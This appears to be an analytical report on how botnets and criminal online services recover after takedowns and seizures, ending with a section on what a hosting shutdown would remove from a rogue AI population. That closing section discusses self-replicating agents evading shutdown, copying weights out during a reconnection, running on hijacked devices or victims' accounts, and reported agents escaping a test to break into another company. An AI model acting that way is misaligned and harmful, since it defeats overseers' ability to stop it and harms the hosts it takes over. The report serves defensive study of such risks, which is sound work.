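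Timing explains little of this difference. The week the researchers used for McColo apparently began on 11 November, so it includes most of a normal day and the hours that weekend when McColo was back online. Including those hours might reduce a 60 percent fall to about 50 percent, but not to 17 percent.

Counting addresses instead of messages could matter more. SecureWorks estimated that a Srizbi bot could send about 190,000 messages a day and a Cutwail bot about 130,000, so replacing Srizbi bots with the same number of Cutwail bots would reduce spam volume, even though the address count might not change. Edwards and colleagues report "essentially identical results" from an analysis of messages per subscriber, but they did not publish it, so it is unclear whether it included the takedowns.

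Two other explanations seem more likely. One is that the equation weights every provider equally, whatever its size. If most of the PCs in the McColo botnets were at a few large providers, total spam would have fallen much further than the average across providers did.

The trap itself may also explain the small fall. A trap records only the botnets whose address lists include it, and Srizbi's share of spam varied widely between sites. The researchers acknowledged that their data might reflect "only a few unsophisticated spam gangs". Their data broadly agreed with industry figures for 2006 and 2009, and with Spamhaus's figures from 2010 until mid-2012, but neither check covers the weeks around the McColo shutdown. Clayton's findings make the small fall more puzzling, because rejections of mail to non-existent addresses dropped by up to 94 percent at his British provider, and a trap's unused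 addresses are a lot like non-existent ones.

Another problem is that the rise to 45 percent above the expected level may have had causes other than the takedown. Each takedown happened once, so each of its terms in the model covers a single calendar week. The coefficient for that week also includes the effect of anything else that changed spam worldwide. For example, the usual year-end rise in spam would look the same as a rebound from the shutdown. Having data from 260 providers doesn't solve this, because a worldwide change would affect them all in the same week.

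In his doctoral dissertation, *Evidence-based Cybersecurity*, Edwards (2016) tested the basic equation by fitting it 10,000 times to a random two thirds of the providers and predicting the rest. The accuracy hardly changed, and leaving out weeks instead of providers gave similar results. These are good tests of the equation, but he ran them before adding the takedown terms, and they cannot separate the effect of a takedown from that of other events in the same weeks.

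DiBenedetto and colleagues also counted senders and found reductions in most regions, whereas in the regression spam sources were up in nearly every region by the sixth week. For McColo, the volume records are better evidence, because many companies with different customers recorded a large fall and a recovery that took months. The regression is more useful for comparing takedowns, since any fixed bias in the trap affects all of them, though the botnets whose spam reached it may have changed over the years.

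### What the six-week limit means

Edwards and colleagues found no statistically significant changes more than six weeks after a takedown, and took this to mean that its effect lasts at most six weeks. But their regression doesn't show that spam recovers within that time.

The takedown terms measure changes from week to week. If they are zero after the sixth week, the takedown is causing no new changes, but the spam level can still be far from where it would otherwise have been. In the period that includes McColo, about 99 percent of any departure from the expected level carries over to the next week, so a fall would take more than a year to shrink by half if nothing else changed the level. In the period that includes Rustock, it would take at least six months. The model therefore implies that spam was still lower because of Rustock's takedown well after the sixth week.

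A recovery can also be too gradual to detect. If spam was at 80 percent of its old level six weeks after the McColo shutdown and at 100 percent after 18 to 20 weeks, it grew by an average of less than 2 percent a week in between. Such small weekly changes could easily fail a significance test in data this variable, and the method would then count each one as zero, even though together they made up a 25 percent increase.

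So the six-week limit isn't a measure of recovery time. Google's estimate that total spam took 18 to 20 weeks to recover is compatible with a regression in which every significant change happened in the first six weeks.

### Did seizing the servers make the difference?

The two largest lasting falls followed the only two of the table's 12 takedowns that involved seizure. If the method made no difference, the chance of those two ranking highest would be 1 in 66. This figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the results and could have noticed others. They also wrote that seizure may not be directly related to a takedown's effectiveness.

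Bredolab's servers were seized four weeks after Spamit.com, a business that paid for pharmacy spam, closed itself. The six-week periods for the two events overlap, so the researchers could not separate their effects and reported a combined one. Spam in the trap had also begun to drop steeply in mid-2010, but the model's second period doesn't start until December. Part of the fall after Bredolab may be due to that general decline, although the Spamit.com row, from the same autumn, shows a small rise.

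The measurement period for Rustock overlaps with that for Coreflood, another botnet, which lost its controllers four weeks later. The combined row for the two botnets shows a 13.8 percent rise over the six weeks from mid-April. If that rise was a delayed rebound from Rustock's takedown, most of the 13.9 percent fall could have disappeared by late May 2011. If the rise was related to Coreflood or something else, the fall may have lasted much longer. In either case, these figures don't show whether Rustock itself returned.

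The cases don't show that police involvement was the deciding factor. Edwards and colleagues attribute both the Rustock and Bredolab seizures to law enforcement, but *Taking Down Botnets* (Dittrich, 2015), a short background paper, classes Rustock's takedown as a civil legal action and Bredolab's as a police one. Law enforcement was also involved in the Mariposa and Coreflood takedowns, and spam sources were up six weeks after both. The regression includes only one case of arrest without seizure, Hermes-Carberp, and spam sources were up 9 percent six weeks later.

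The difference has a plausible explanation. Cutting a server's connection leaves the operator with the machine and its contents, so McColo's customers could copy their data to Russia when the network briefly came back. An operator who loses the machine needs a backup elsewhere. Seizing only a domain name takes much less from the operator. The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to attack-for-hire sites in December 2022, and police were still seizing such sites two years later, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025).

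### Following three malware operations for a year

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) examines what operators did after losing their servers, which a count of spam sources can't show. It tracks three operations that spread malware, each of which was a target of a takedown in late 2015 or closely linked to one. Its data come from Symantec, which recorded 81.5 million file downloads by 12 million consenting users on 53 days, one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016. The records include the server each file came from and the program that fetched it, so the researchers could count the servers, domain names and malware versions that each operation was using.

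Dridex, which stole bank logins, grew during its takedown. Police had arrested one of its operators in August 2015, and from 9 October to 8 December agencies sinkholed the botnet, redirecting its bots' traffic to servers the agencies controlled. The number of servers Dridex used rose throughout those two months and continued to rise until the end of February. Dridex also began to install other malware, including competing programs.

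Some of the increase was in servers in the United States and Britain, the countries leading the operation, so the researchers suggested that Dridex's operators might be retaliating. They also give a more mundane explanation, that the agencies had redirected traffic bound for the controllers while the malware came from other servers. Dridex declined from March, three months after the sinkholing ended, but the reason is not clear from the data.

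In early December 2015, the authorities used both sinkholing and seizure against Dorkbot, a worm that also spread on USB sticks. Dorkbot's server use dropped sharply but briefly, and the number of downloads hardly changed. Even the drop may not have been due to the takedown, because Dorkbot's activity rose and fell all year. It also regularly switched its main server from one country to another. The main server was in Poland from mid-November to mid-December, including during the takedown.

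Upatre's fall was much larger. Upatre installed other malware, above all the bank-fraud program Dyre. Around 18 November 2015, Russian police arrested Dyre's operators in Moscow and seized equipment. Upatre's use of servers then fell for several weeks, as did the number of versions in circulation. The number of domain names it used stayed low until mid-April 2016. It rose again after Upatre switched from spreading through e-mail services to using a file-sharing site and computer-generated Russian domain names, 139 of them on a single day. The interruption lasted about five months when measured by domain names, but the number of server addresses had still not recovered when the data ended in September.

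Ife and colleagues consider their results consistent with the view that seizure has larger and longer effects. Upatre supports this view, although the arrests targeted the operators of Dyre, and the researchers could not say how the two operations were connected. Dorkbot fits poorly because its servers were also seized, yet it barely paused. It probably survived because it was spread over several countries and already moved regularly.

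The data had only one reading a week, so they could also miss a shutdown and recovery that took only days. The researchers had few details of what the police had disabled in each case. They warn that botnets chosen for takedown may differ from the rest, so three operations are weak evidence for general rules.

### Takedowns that missed part of the network

A takedown can fail because it was incomplete. In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) developed a way to check this for botnets that find their controllers through domain names. They started with the names in a court order, then used domain lookup records from a large North American internet provider to find other names that had pointed to the same servers in the week before the takedown. From these they picked out the names that known malware had contacted and those with a bad reputation. They also ran samples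 of the malware while blocking its controllers, to see what it would try next.

A bot generates a lookup each time it looks for its controller, so the number of lookups is a rough guide to the number of bots. The researchers calculated the ratio of lookups of the names they had found to lookups of the names in the takedown, over 14 days around the takedown. A ratio above 1 suggests that the takedown missed part of the network.

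| Takedown | Lookups of names linked to malware | Lookups of names with a bad reputation | Backup method in the malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, Sept 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 | Peer-to-peer |
| Zeus, March 2012 | 1.0 | 3.9 | None in 2,825 samples |
| 3322.org, Sept 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 | None in 10,135 samples |

In the third and worst case, Microsoft took over the system that answered lookups for every name ending in 3322.org, to disable the Nitol botnet. It redirected the names it considered malicious and continued to answer normally for the others. By this measure, Microsoft missed most of the malicious traffic and gave the remaining criminal names more reliable service than before.

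The bad-reputation column is less certain than the one beside it because a name can have a bad reputation without belonging to the botnet, and the researchers had no definitive list to check against. For Zeus, Microsoft also redirected more names than the court order listed. Against that larger set, the ratios were 0.6 and 2.2.

Kelihos shows why a complete disconnection may not last. Lookups of the listed names stopped entirely on the day of the takedown, and Nadji and colleagues judged it largely a success. But the malware had a peer-to-peer backup, which let bots pass instructions to each other without a central controller, and new versions of Kelihos soon appeared. In the regression, spam sources were up 32 percent six weeks later. The two studies don't really conflict, because a 14-day window can show whether a takedown reached everything but not whether the operators rebuilt.

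This difference affects the study's most optimistic result. The study covered 45 botnets active in April 2013 and concluded that action against domain names alone could probably disable 42 of them. Its table lists 25 with no backup method and 17 with only a fixed list of extra names. The other three used domain-generation algorithms or peer-to-peer links. So five years after McColo, most of these operators had not prepared for losing their controllers. But the study didn't measure how quickly they could have infected new PCs, which can matter more than the backups.

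### What made an interruption last

In 2012, defenders sinkholed a new version of Kelihos, but the criminals had rebuilt the network by the next day. Dittrich explains that the engineers had focused on the controllers and paid little attention to how the malware spread, so the operators could infect new PCs within hours, probably for $10,000 or less. He estimated that this was possibly a hundredth of what the engineers' time would have cost at market rates. In the regression, the takedown had no significant effect in the first week, and spam sources were 30 percent above the expected level after six weeks.

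Defenders also had to keep control of what they had taken. Mariposa had about 600,000 bots when a group of companies and police took over its domain names in December 2009. According to Nadji and colleagues, its operators got the names back by bribing a registrar, then used the botnet to flood the website of Defence Intelligence, one of the companies involved, with traffic. The attack also knocked out the networks of a university and several government agencies that shared its internet provider. Dittrich adds that the operator might never have been caught without a mistake he made during the fight. The takedown eventually led to a conviction, but it first gave the operator a reason to attack. The number of spam sources had already risen 36 percent in the first week after the takedown, which Edwards and colleagues thought might be connected with the loss of control.

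The defenders against the Conficker worm had a much harder technical problem than FireEye had with Srizbi, but they kept control. Conficker had infected millions of computers, and its later versions generated 50,000 new domain names a day. A working group of companies, registries and governments worked out the algorithm and registered all of each day's names in advance. FireEye could not afford to keep registering Srizbi's domains. The Conficker group succeeded because the organisations that run the domain-name system took part, which a single security company could not arrange.

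## When a criminal service returns, do its customers return too?

In the best-measured case, most customers did not return. In December 2022, the FBI seized the domain names of 48 websites that sold attacks on other sites. Twenty-five came back under new names, most within a day, but together they drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the seized sites had. Even so, the number of attacks worldwide returned to its earlier level in about six weeks, because customers could buy attacks elsewhere.

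### McColo's other customers

McColo hosted much besides botnet controllers, but nobody appears to have measured how soon its other customers got back online. Krebs reported dozens of fake pharmacy domains there, in a passage reprinted by Linux Today. According to Computerworld, McColo also hosted a server on which RSA Security had found the details of more than 500,000 stolen bank and card accounts.

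The evidence from the time is a few remarks. Paul Ferguson of Trend Micro, one of ten researchers who had documented McColo's customers, told Computerworld within three days of the shutdown that criminals already seemed to be moving servers and domain names to other hosts. He thought the move would cost them money and help researchers track them. rbnexploit (2009), a blog about a criminal host called the Russian Business Network, found that at least one site, fraudcrew.com, was still online just after the shutdown, at an address that had a McColo name but belonged to a block on Hurricane Electric's own network.

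In the summer of 2009, the same blog listed the customers of Real Host, the Latvian company that lost its connection that August. Some had been part of the Russian Business Network, and many people had thought they were gone. One was Barwells Group, which recruited people to pass stolen money through their own bank accounts. The Russian Business Network had scattered in 2007, so these businesses were still operating well over a year later. This doesn't show how quickly they recovered, because they could have been running elsewhere for most of that period.

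Researchers know more about the fake pharmacies, because rival groups hacked each other and leaked the records. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed three pharmacy programmes with more than $185 million in sales. Each programme ran the websites, took the payments and arranged for suppliers to ship the drugs. Independent affiliates did the advertising, by sending spam or manipulating search results, and earned 30 to 40 percent of each sale. Many of the largest botnets, including Rustock, Mega-D and Cutwail, sent spam for these programmes.

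An affiliate could work for several programmes at once and leave any of them at will. If a programme closed, its affiliates still had their botnets and could advertise for another. SpamIt, one of the three, closed in October 2010, and Edwards and colleagues, using a regression, found no fall in spam sources over the next six weeks.

Some of the pharmacies' customers didn't need spam to find them. Krebs on Security (2012) reports that repeat orders made up 27 percent of average revenue at GlavMed, another of the programmes, and 38 percent at SpamIt. A pharmacy that got its website back could probably expect some of this income before its advertisers recovered. But most of the money came from new buyers. If a programme had its websites at McColo and its affiliates' botnets had their controllers there too, the shutdown interrupted both the websites and the spam that brought in new buyers.

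### The seizures of attack-for-hire sites

*Assessing the Aftermath*, led by Anh Vu of the University of Cambridge, is the most detailed study of what customers do after a criminal service goes down. The team included Clayton, who had measured how the McColo shutdown affected a British provider's mail. The study covers booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to force it offline. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need almost no technical skill. Some use booters to knock opponents out of online games, and teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams.

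In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to the 48 largest booters it could act against, about half of those operating at the time. Registrars and other American companies redirected the names to a warning page that the researchers ran. In May 2023, American authorities seized another 13 names from 11 booters, nine of which had also lost names in December. The authorities seized domain names, not hosting, so an operator who still had the software needed only a new name and somewhere to run the site.

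| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters that lost domain names | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new name to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The operators took longer to return the second time, but the extra delay came before they registered a new name. After that, they were much quicker than the first time, presumably because they were better prepared. The return of all 11 booters is less impressive than it looks, because nine of them had already come back once and the operators most likely to quit had done so in December.

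### How many visitors came back

The researchers' warning page logged people who tried to reach a seized site, but not visits before the seizure or visits to the new names. For those, they used estimates from Similarweb, which measures web traffic. Similarweb's numbers were lower than the logged ones but mostly rose and fell with them, with a correlation of 0.81.

Before the December seizures, the 49 names attracted 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. The new names levelled off at about 5,000 within two weeks. The researchers describe this as 80 to 90 percent below the earlier traffic, although these rounded figures imply 75 to 80 percent. After the May seizures, the operators' next set of names attracted hardly anyone. By the end of September 2023, the old and new names together had about 4,000 visits a day.

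This probably overstates how many customers a typical returning booter lost, because the earlier traffic includes visits to the 23 booters that never came back. If those 23 had attracted half of the visits, the other 25 would have lost 50 to 60 percent of theirs. The study doesn't give this split, so the loss could be anywhere between that and the published range, or smaller if the booters that quit had been the busiest.

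Customers had practical reasons to drift away. Many operators had erased their records for safety, so customers had to open new accounts. Some operators offered extra days on existing subscriptions as compensation. Operators announced their new names on Telegram, which helped only customers who followed the right channel. A major site that listed working booters shut itself down after the first seizures, and booters also disappeared from search results.

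About 25 percent of the 653,107 internet addresses that contacted the warning page had tried more than one of the seized booter sites. An address isn't the same as a person, but this suggests that at least a quarter of visitors already knew of an alternative.

Some customers were other booters, because smaller sites often resell the capacity of larger ones by sending them attack requests automatically. These requests to the seized sites fell from about 1,400 sessions a day to fewer than 300 within a week. One user, probably a reseller, was still requesting three-hour attacks months later and apparently hadn't noticed the service was gone.

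### What happened to the number of attacks

No single source counts all the world's denial-of-service attacks, so the researchers compared four. Hopscotch and AmpPot are networks of decoy machines that record one common type of attack. The attacker sends small requests to badly configured machines, forging the victim's address as the sender, and the machines send much larger replies to the victim. These attacks use UDP, an internet protocol that doesn't verify the sender's address. NETSCOUT, a company that sells protection against attacks, counts alerts from its customers, including alerts about attacks over TCP, the other main protocol. The fourth source is the attack counters that booters display on their websites, which the team had copied every Monday for two years.

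The researchers fitted a regression to the weekly counts, allowing for the season and the general trend. The last two columns below, calculated from its coefficients, show how far attacks differed from the expected level after the December 2022 seizures and at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable action.

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the seizures | December 2022 effect | Christmas 2021 effect |
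|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 → 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 → 40,000 | −43% | Not significant |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 → 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 → 240,000 | Not significant | −20% |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million → 45 million | −13% | Not significant |

The researchers put the fall at 20 to 40 percent. Part of it may have been the usual holiday dip, because Hopscotch and NETSCOUT show a similar fall in UDP attacks a year earlier. The data cover only two Christmases, which gives the regression little data for separating the two causes. AmpPot and the booters' own counters are better evidence that the seizures had an effect, since neither shows a significant dip in 2021. The researchers treat their estimate as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

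The number of attacks stayed down for about six weeks at most, and in the Hopscotch data it then rose above its earlier level. This is an estimate of how long the drop lasted, unlike the six-week window in the spam-trap regression. None of the sources shows a significant effect from the May seizures.

Attacks recovered even though visitor numbers at the seized booters did not, because other sellers were available. Two booters that accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks survived both rounds of seizures. They stayed about the same size, whereas a leading booter had absorbed the displaced customers after similar seizures in 2018. The booters' own counters suggest that the recovery came from new, smaller sites, none of which gained a large share of the market.

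### Lumma Stealer's two returns

Lumma Stealer is malware that copies passwords and private files from infected PCs. Its developers rent it to other criminals, who spread it through fake software downloads, email, and bogus web pages that ask visitors to prove they are human. In May 2025, police and security companies seized or blocked about 2,300 of the domain names it used, including five where customers logged in.

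According to Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025), Lumma's main developer claimed on a criminal forum that the authorities couldn't physically reach its server, but had broken into it twice and wiped its disks, including the backups. He said they had also replaced the login page with one that collected customers' internet addresses and tried to access their webcams. Lumma's operators nevertheless began rebuilding within weeks. They moved many domains away from Cloudflare, an American company that had hidden their servers' location, and used data centres in Russia.

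Trend Micro and ESET (2025), another security company, which had taken part in the operation, tracked Lumma for the rest of the year. Each could see only the controllers it was monitoring and attacks on computers that its own products protected.

| When | Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Trend Micro | Accounts that Lumma targeted | Slight dip in May, then a steady return to usual levels in June and July |
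| Second half of 2025 against the first | ESET | Attack attempts detected | Down 86%, from over 60,000 to under 9,000 |
| September and October | ESET | Controller domains in use each day | Sharp drop from 17 September, back to the earlier count by 7 October |
| September and October | Trend Micro | New samples, controllers and targeted computers | Decline from early September, rise from the week of 20 October |

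The first two rows seem to contradict each other. ESET also wrote that detections had soon returned to levels similar to those before the takedown, which is hard to reconcile with its own totals. Lumma averaged more than 10,000 detections a month in the first half of the year, and had fewer in the whole second half than in one of those average months. If detections did return to an earlier level, they must have done so only briefly, or matched only a quiet period. Trend Micro counted targets rather than attempts, so both rows could also be right if Lumma was reaching as many targets with fewer attempts on each.

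ESET's figures suggest that Lumma lost many customers after the May operation. Detections of the bogus human-verification pages, which had been one of the main ways of spreading Lumma, fell 96 percent, from more than 1.6 million in the first half of the year to under 60,000 in the second. ESET thought several groups that used the pages might have abandoned Lumma. This evidence is indirect, because the figures count a method of distribution, not customers, and criminals still used the same trick to spread other malware.

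The second interruption began in late August, when unknown people started publishing what they claimed were the passport numbers, bank details and passwords of five members of the Lumma operation. According to Trend Micro's *Shifts in the Underground* (2025), competitors were allegedly behind the campaign, and nobody has independently verified the details. On 17 September, someone reportedly also took over the Telegram accounts the operators used to communicate with customers. Customers began discussing replacements, and many reported moving to the rival services Vidar and StealC. Business also fell at Amadey, which criminals had used to install Lumma on victims' computers.

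Less than a week after Lumma's domains began to disappear, ESET saw a couple of them pointing to a single address. The daily number of domains was back at its earlier level 20 days after the drop began, but the service was in poor condition. Trend Micro's *Increase in Lumma Stealer Activity Coincides with Use of Adaptive Browser Fingerprinting* (2025) describes new samples that contained the address of one working controller and outdated addresses, some of which Microsoft now controlled. Fake Lumma channels on Telegram may also have confused customers.

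Jakub Tomanek, an analyst at ESET, couldn't tell whether customers or the operators themselves were spreading the new versions of Lumma, so the number of domains is a poor guide to whether customers had returned. By March 2026, Recorded Future (2026) considered Lumma resilient, but named Vidar as the service that had outperformed its competitors in 2025.

The May 2025 actions also hit Danabot, another malware service and a target of Operation Endgame, a series of international police actions. An ESET press release, reprinted by Cybersecurity Asia, reports that Danabot's activity was 52 percent higher in the first half of 2025 than in the previous six months. That figure covers the period before the disruption, so it gives a starting level but doesn't show how long recovery took. For LockBit, which rented out ransomware, *Assessing the Aftermath* cites a return one week after a police operation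 in 2024, but this doesn't show how many of its customers came back.

### Why servers, customers and attacks recover at different speeds

Operators can replace servers and domain names on their own. A booter's operator could have a site running two hours after registering a name, and Lumma's operators registered dozens of domains a week. Getting customers back takes longer because each one has to learn the new address, trust that it is genuine and decide that the service is still worth paying for.

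Bots are easier to recover than customers. A stranded Srizbi bot automatically tried to reconnect to its operator and could not switch to a rival on its own, while a booter customer paying a few dollars a month loses little by leaving.

Easy switching between services also helps total harm recover, as it probably did when spammers changed botnets after the McColo shutdown. A criminal who moves from Lumma to Vidar still steals passwords, so Lumma's loss of a customer may make little difference to victims.

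How quickly total harm recovers probably depends on how easily other suppliers can expand. A new booter doesn't need to build its own attack network if it can buy capacity from a larger one. Much of that capacity survived the seizures, and attacks recovered in about six weeks. By Google's count, spam took 18 to 20 weeks to recover after the McColo shutdown, when the surviving botnets probably had less spare capacity to rent out. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two actions differed in kind and the seizures hit a smaller share of their market.

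### Reputation and the fear of arrest

After a police operation against a service, its customers have reason to worry about who now has its records. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) added to that worry by running fake booters, which let people register and then showed them a warning. The sites received about 7,000 visits in the two months around the December 2022 seizures. In March 2023 the agency revealed that it had set them up, and customers could no longer be sure that a new booter was real.

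Most booter customers would have been easy to trace. Fewer than 3 percent of visits to the seized sites came through a known proxy or virtual private network, and none came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. On Hack Forums, a large forum, posts about the NCA's campaign increasingly mentioned the risk of arrest. Five years earlier, users had mostly described the British police as unskilled. There were few such posts, but messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels also fell over two months, from about 1,000 a week to 300.

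Fear seems to have affected some operators too. Two of the 23 who didn't return announced that they were giving up, and offered their source code for sale or looked for freelance programming work. The others left without saying why. The researchers suggest that seizures may drive out only the less committed operators, which fits the return of every booter that lost its domain name in May.

It is harder to say how much reputation mattered for Lumma. In Trend Micro's data, Lumma dipped slightly after the police operation and declined sharply after its alleged operators were exposed, which suggests that customers cared more about the exposure. But ESET's figures show that Lumma was already much weaker than in the first half of the year. The police may also have damaged customers' trust in May, if the developer was right about the fake login page. Customers also had a commercial reason to leave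 in September, because the service had become unreliable and its support had disappeared.

The longest-lasting effect on attacks that *Assessing the Aftermath* describes came from advertising aimed at customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that booter attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect vanished soon after the adverts ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. When police seized another 27 booters in December 2024, they also identified 300 users for further action.

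## What would a hosting shutdown take away from a rogue AI population?

A hosting shutdown would stop every agent that depended on the lost servers. The McColo shutdown did much less damage to the botnets, because the infected PCs kept running and some later reconnected to their operators, which an agent on a switched-off server couldn't do. But copies running elsewhere might not need a controller to carry on, so the damage would depend on how many copies ran outside the affected host.

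Any answer is inference, because nobody has documented a rogue AI population. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying in October 2026 that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The evidence consists of laboratory tests, a few real incidents and the comparison with botnets.

### Which parts match

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly sends text to an AI model and acts on the replies, for example by running commands on a computer. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and running it takes a lot of computation. A shutdown would affect rogue agents differently depending on where their model runs. Some might run their own copy on processors they had rented or hijacked, while others might call a model that a company hosts, as most ordinary agents do.

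| Part of a spam botnet | Agents with their own model | Agents that call a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Infected PCs | Machines powerful enough to run the model | Small servers that run the agent program |
| Controller | None needed | The company's model |
| Hosting provider | Whoever supplies the processors | The server's host and the model company |
| Human operators | The agents, perhaps with human helpers | The agents, perhaps with human helpers |
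| Paying spammers | Whatever income pays for the processors | Whatever income pays for the servers and the model |

A botnet's controller is the closest match to what a shutdown would take from a rogue AI population, but only for agents that call a hosted model. A Srizbi bot had nothing to send without a fresh template, and these agents have nothing to act on without the model's replies. Closing an agent's account would have much the same effect as disconnecting McColo had on Srizbi. Agents with their own model don't have this weakness, because each machine holds everything needed to keep running.

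The effect also depends on whether a shutdown disconnects the servers or switches them off. An agent running its own model on a server could keep computing after being disconnected, but it couldn't earn money, reach other copies or do anything outside the building. If the connection came back for a few hours, as McColo's did, the agent could resume its work or copy itself elsewhere. An agent that used a model hosted elsewhere would stop as soon as it lost the connection. Seizing the servers would stop both kinds of agent.

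### Agents that run their own model

A hosting shutdown would take away the most expensive thing that agents with their own model need, the processors, because the host supplies them. Spam botnets sent their spam from hijacked PCs that no host controlled, and sending spam takes so little computation that almost any home PC would do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. Comparatively few places can supply that, and their owners usually know who is paying for it.

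Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, tested whether AI models still need a datacenter to copy themselves in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They looked at cheap household devices such as TV boxes, which often have poor security. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports results from the study.

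| What they measured | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a model running on nine kinds of hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Worked on eight |
| Speed of one model spread over 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.39 tokens a second |
| Spreading through eight simulated devices with an open entrance | GLM-5.2, 744 billion parameters | All eight in four of five trials, seven in the other |
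| Estimated time to set up one new host at the TV boxes' speed | Qwen3.5-9B | 28–51 hours |
| The same | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 71–150 hours |

In the third test, GLM-5.2 was too big for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. None of the other freely downloadable models could complete the sequence without its help. GLM-5.2 therefore acted as a controller, and switching off its server would have stopped the spread. The population that Zhou and Freeman warn about, with no central point to shut off, needs a model that is capable enough to do the whole job and small enough to fit on the devices. They project that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will reach the necessary capability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

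Even then, household devices would provide very little computing power. Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, could have run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, with 15 devices sharing each copy. Anthropic estimates that their total output would have matched that of roughly 40 H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors. Data centres often put eight H100s in one server, so the whole botnet would have matched about five servers. By the same ratio, a botnet of 260,000 devices, the size of Srizbi at its peak, would match about five H100s.

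Anthropic says a real replicator could use better hardware than TV boxes and wouldn't have to run a model on every device. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which a model running on a single graphics processor drove a worm through an isolated test network. Many ordinary machines have such a processor. Losing one data centre would hurt a population of these worms much less than it would hurt agents that needed racks of specialised equipment.

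A hosting shutdown would not take away an open model's weights, because the agents could download them again. But agents running on a company's private model would have to copy the weights out before losing access. A model of 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte. At the speed Trend Micro saw data leaving McColo during its weekend back online, copying a terabyte would take more than 18 hours, and the longest estimate of how long that connection lasted is 12 hours.

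### Agents that call a hosted model

These agents are much easier to copy. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, uses the example of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes, and the rest of the program is freely available. Even with a megabyte of notes and history, a copy would take about a second to upload on a slow home connection, compared with more than nine days for the terabyte model.

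The agents are light, but they depend on the company that hosts their server and the company that hosts their model, and either can cut them off. The essay also lists cutting off their money and exploiting flaws in their software as ways to stop them. According to the essay, an agent can switch to another company's model, but at the time only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent going for long, which left few alternatives. A population that depended on a handful of model companies would be even more concentrated than the botnets at McColo.

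The best real example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, linked it to the break-in and went public two days later. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had contained the problem. The agents were part of OpenAI's own tests, so the company could stop them without another host's help. But it noticed them only after they had broken into Hugging Face, which had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

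In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, said this advantage could disappear if a system arranged to run on outside hardware, where its developer could no longer unplug it. Similarly, the discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that agents that begin with a commercial model could start running open models themselves as those models improve, and the two kinds of population would then merge.

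Closing accounts also works less well if the accounts belong to victims. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes an agent that Symantec caught in a decoy system in the summer of 2026. Criminals had built it to find other people's exposed AI services, run on them at the owners' expense and install cryptocurrency-mining software. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec's report doesn't include the number of victims. This wasn't a rogue AI population, since people had built the agent and profited from it, but it shows that an agent doesn't need an account of its own. A model company could still block such an agent, but would have to tell the agent's requests apart from the legitimate customer's.

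The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced after the Hugging Face incident, would require AI companies to create a single access point for shutting down their AI. As the Los Angeles Times describes the bill, this would work against agents that call a hosted model, but a company's switch can't reach a copy of the weights on someone else's machine.

### Contacts, cash and a legal identity

The botnet operators recovered partly because they were people who could do business. Renting servers, registering domain names and setting up new companies all required someone a supplier would accept as a customer, even if the name or payment was false.

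Agents have so far struggled with some of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, current models can't reliably pass the identity checks needed to get access to cloud computing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models did well at obtaining computing power, for example at finding their way around a cloud provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto that computing power and keep their access. The two findings are compatible, because using a provider's website is easier than passing its identity checks. The institute also cautions that a model that passed every separate test might still fail to replicate from start to finish.

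Copying and keeping access to servers matter most for a population trying to recover from a shutdown. An agent that can rent a server but not keep it would lose capacity even without a takedown.

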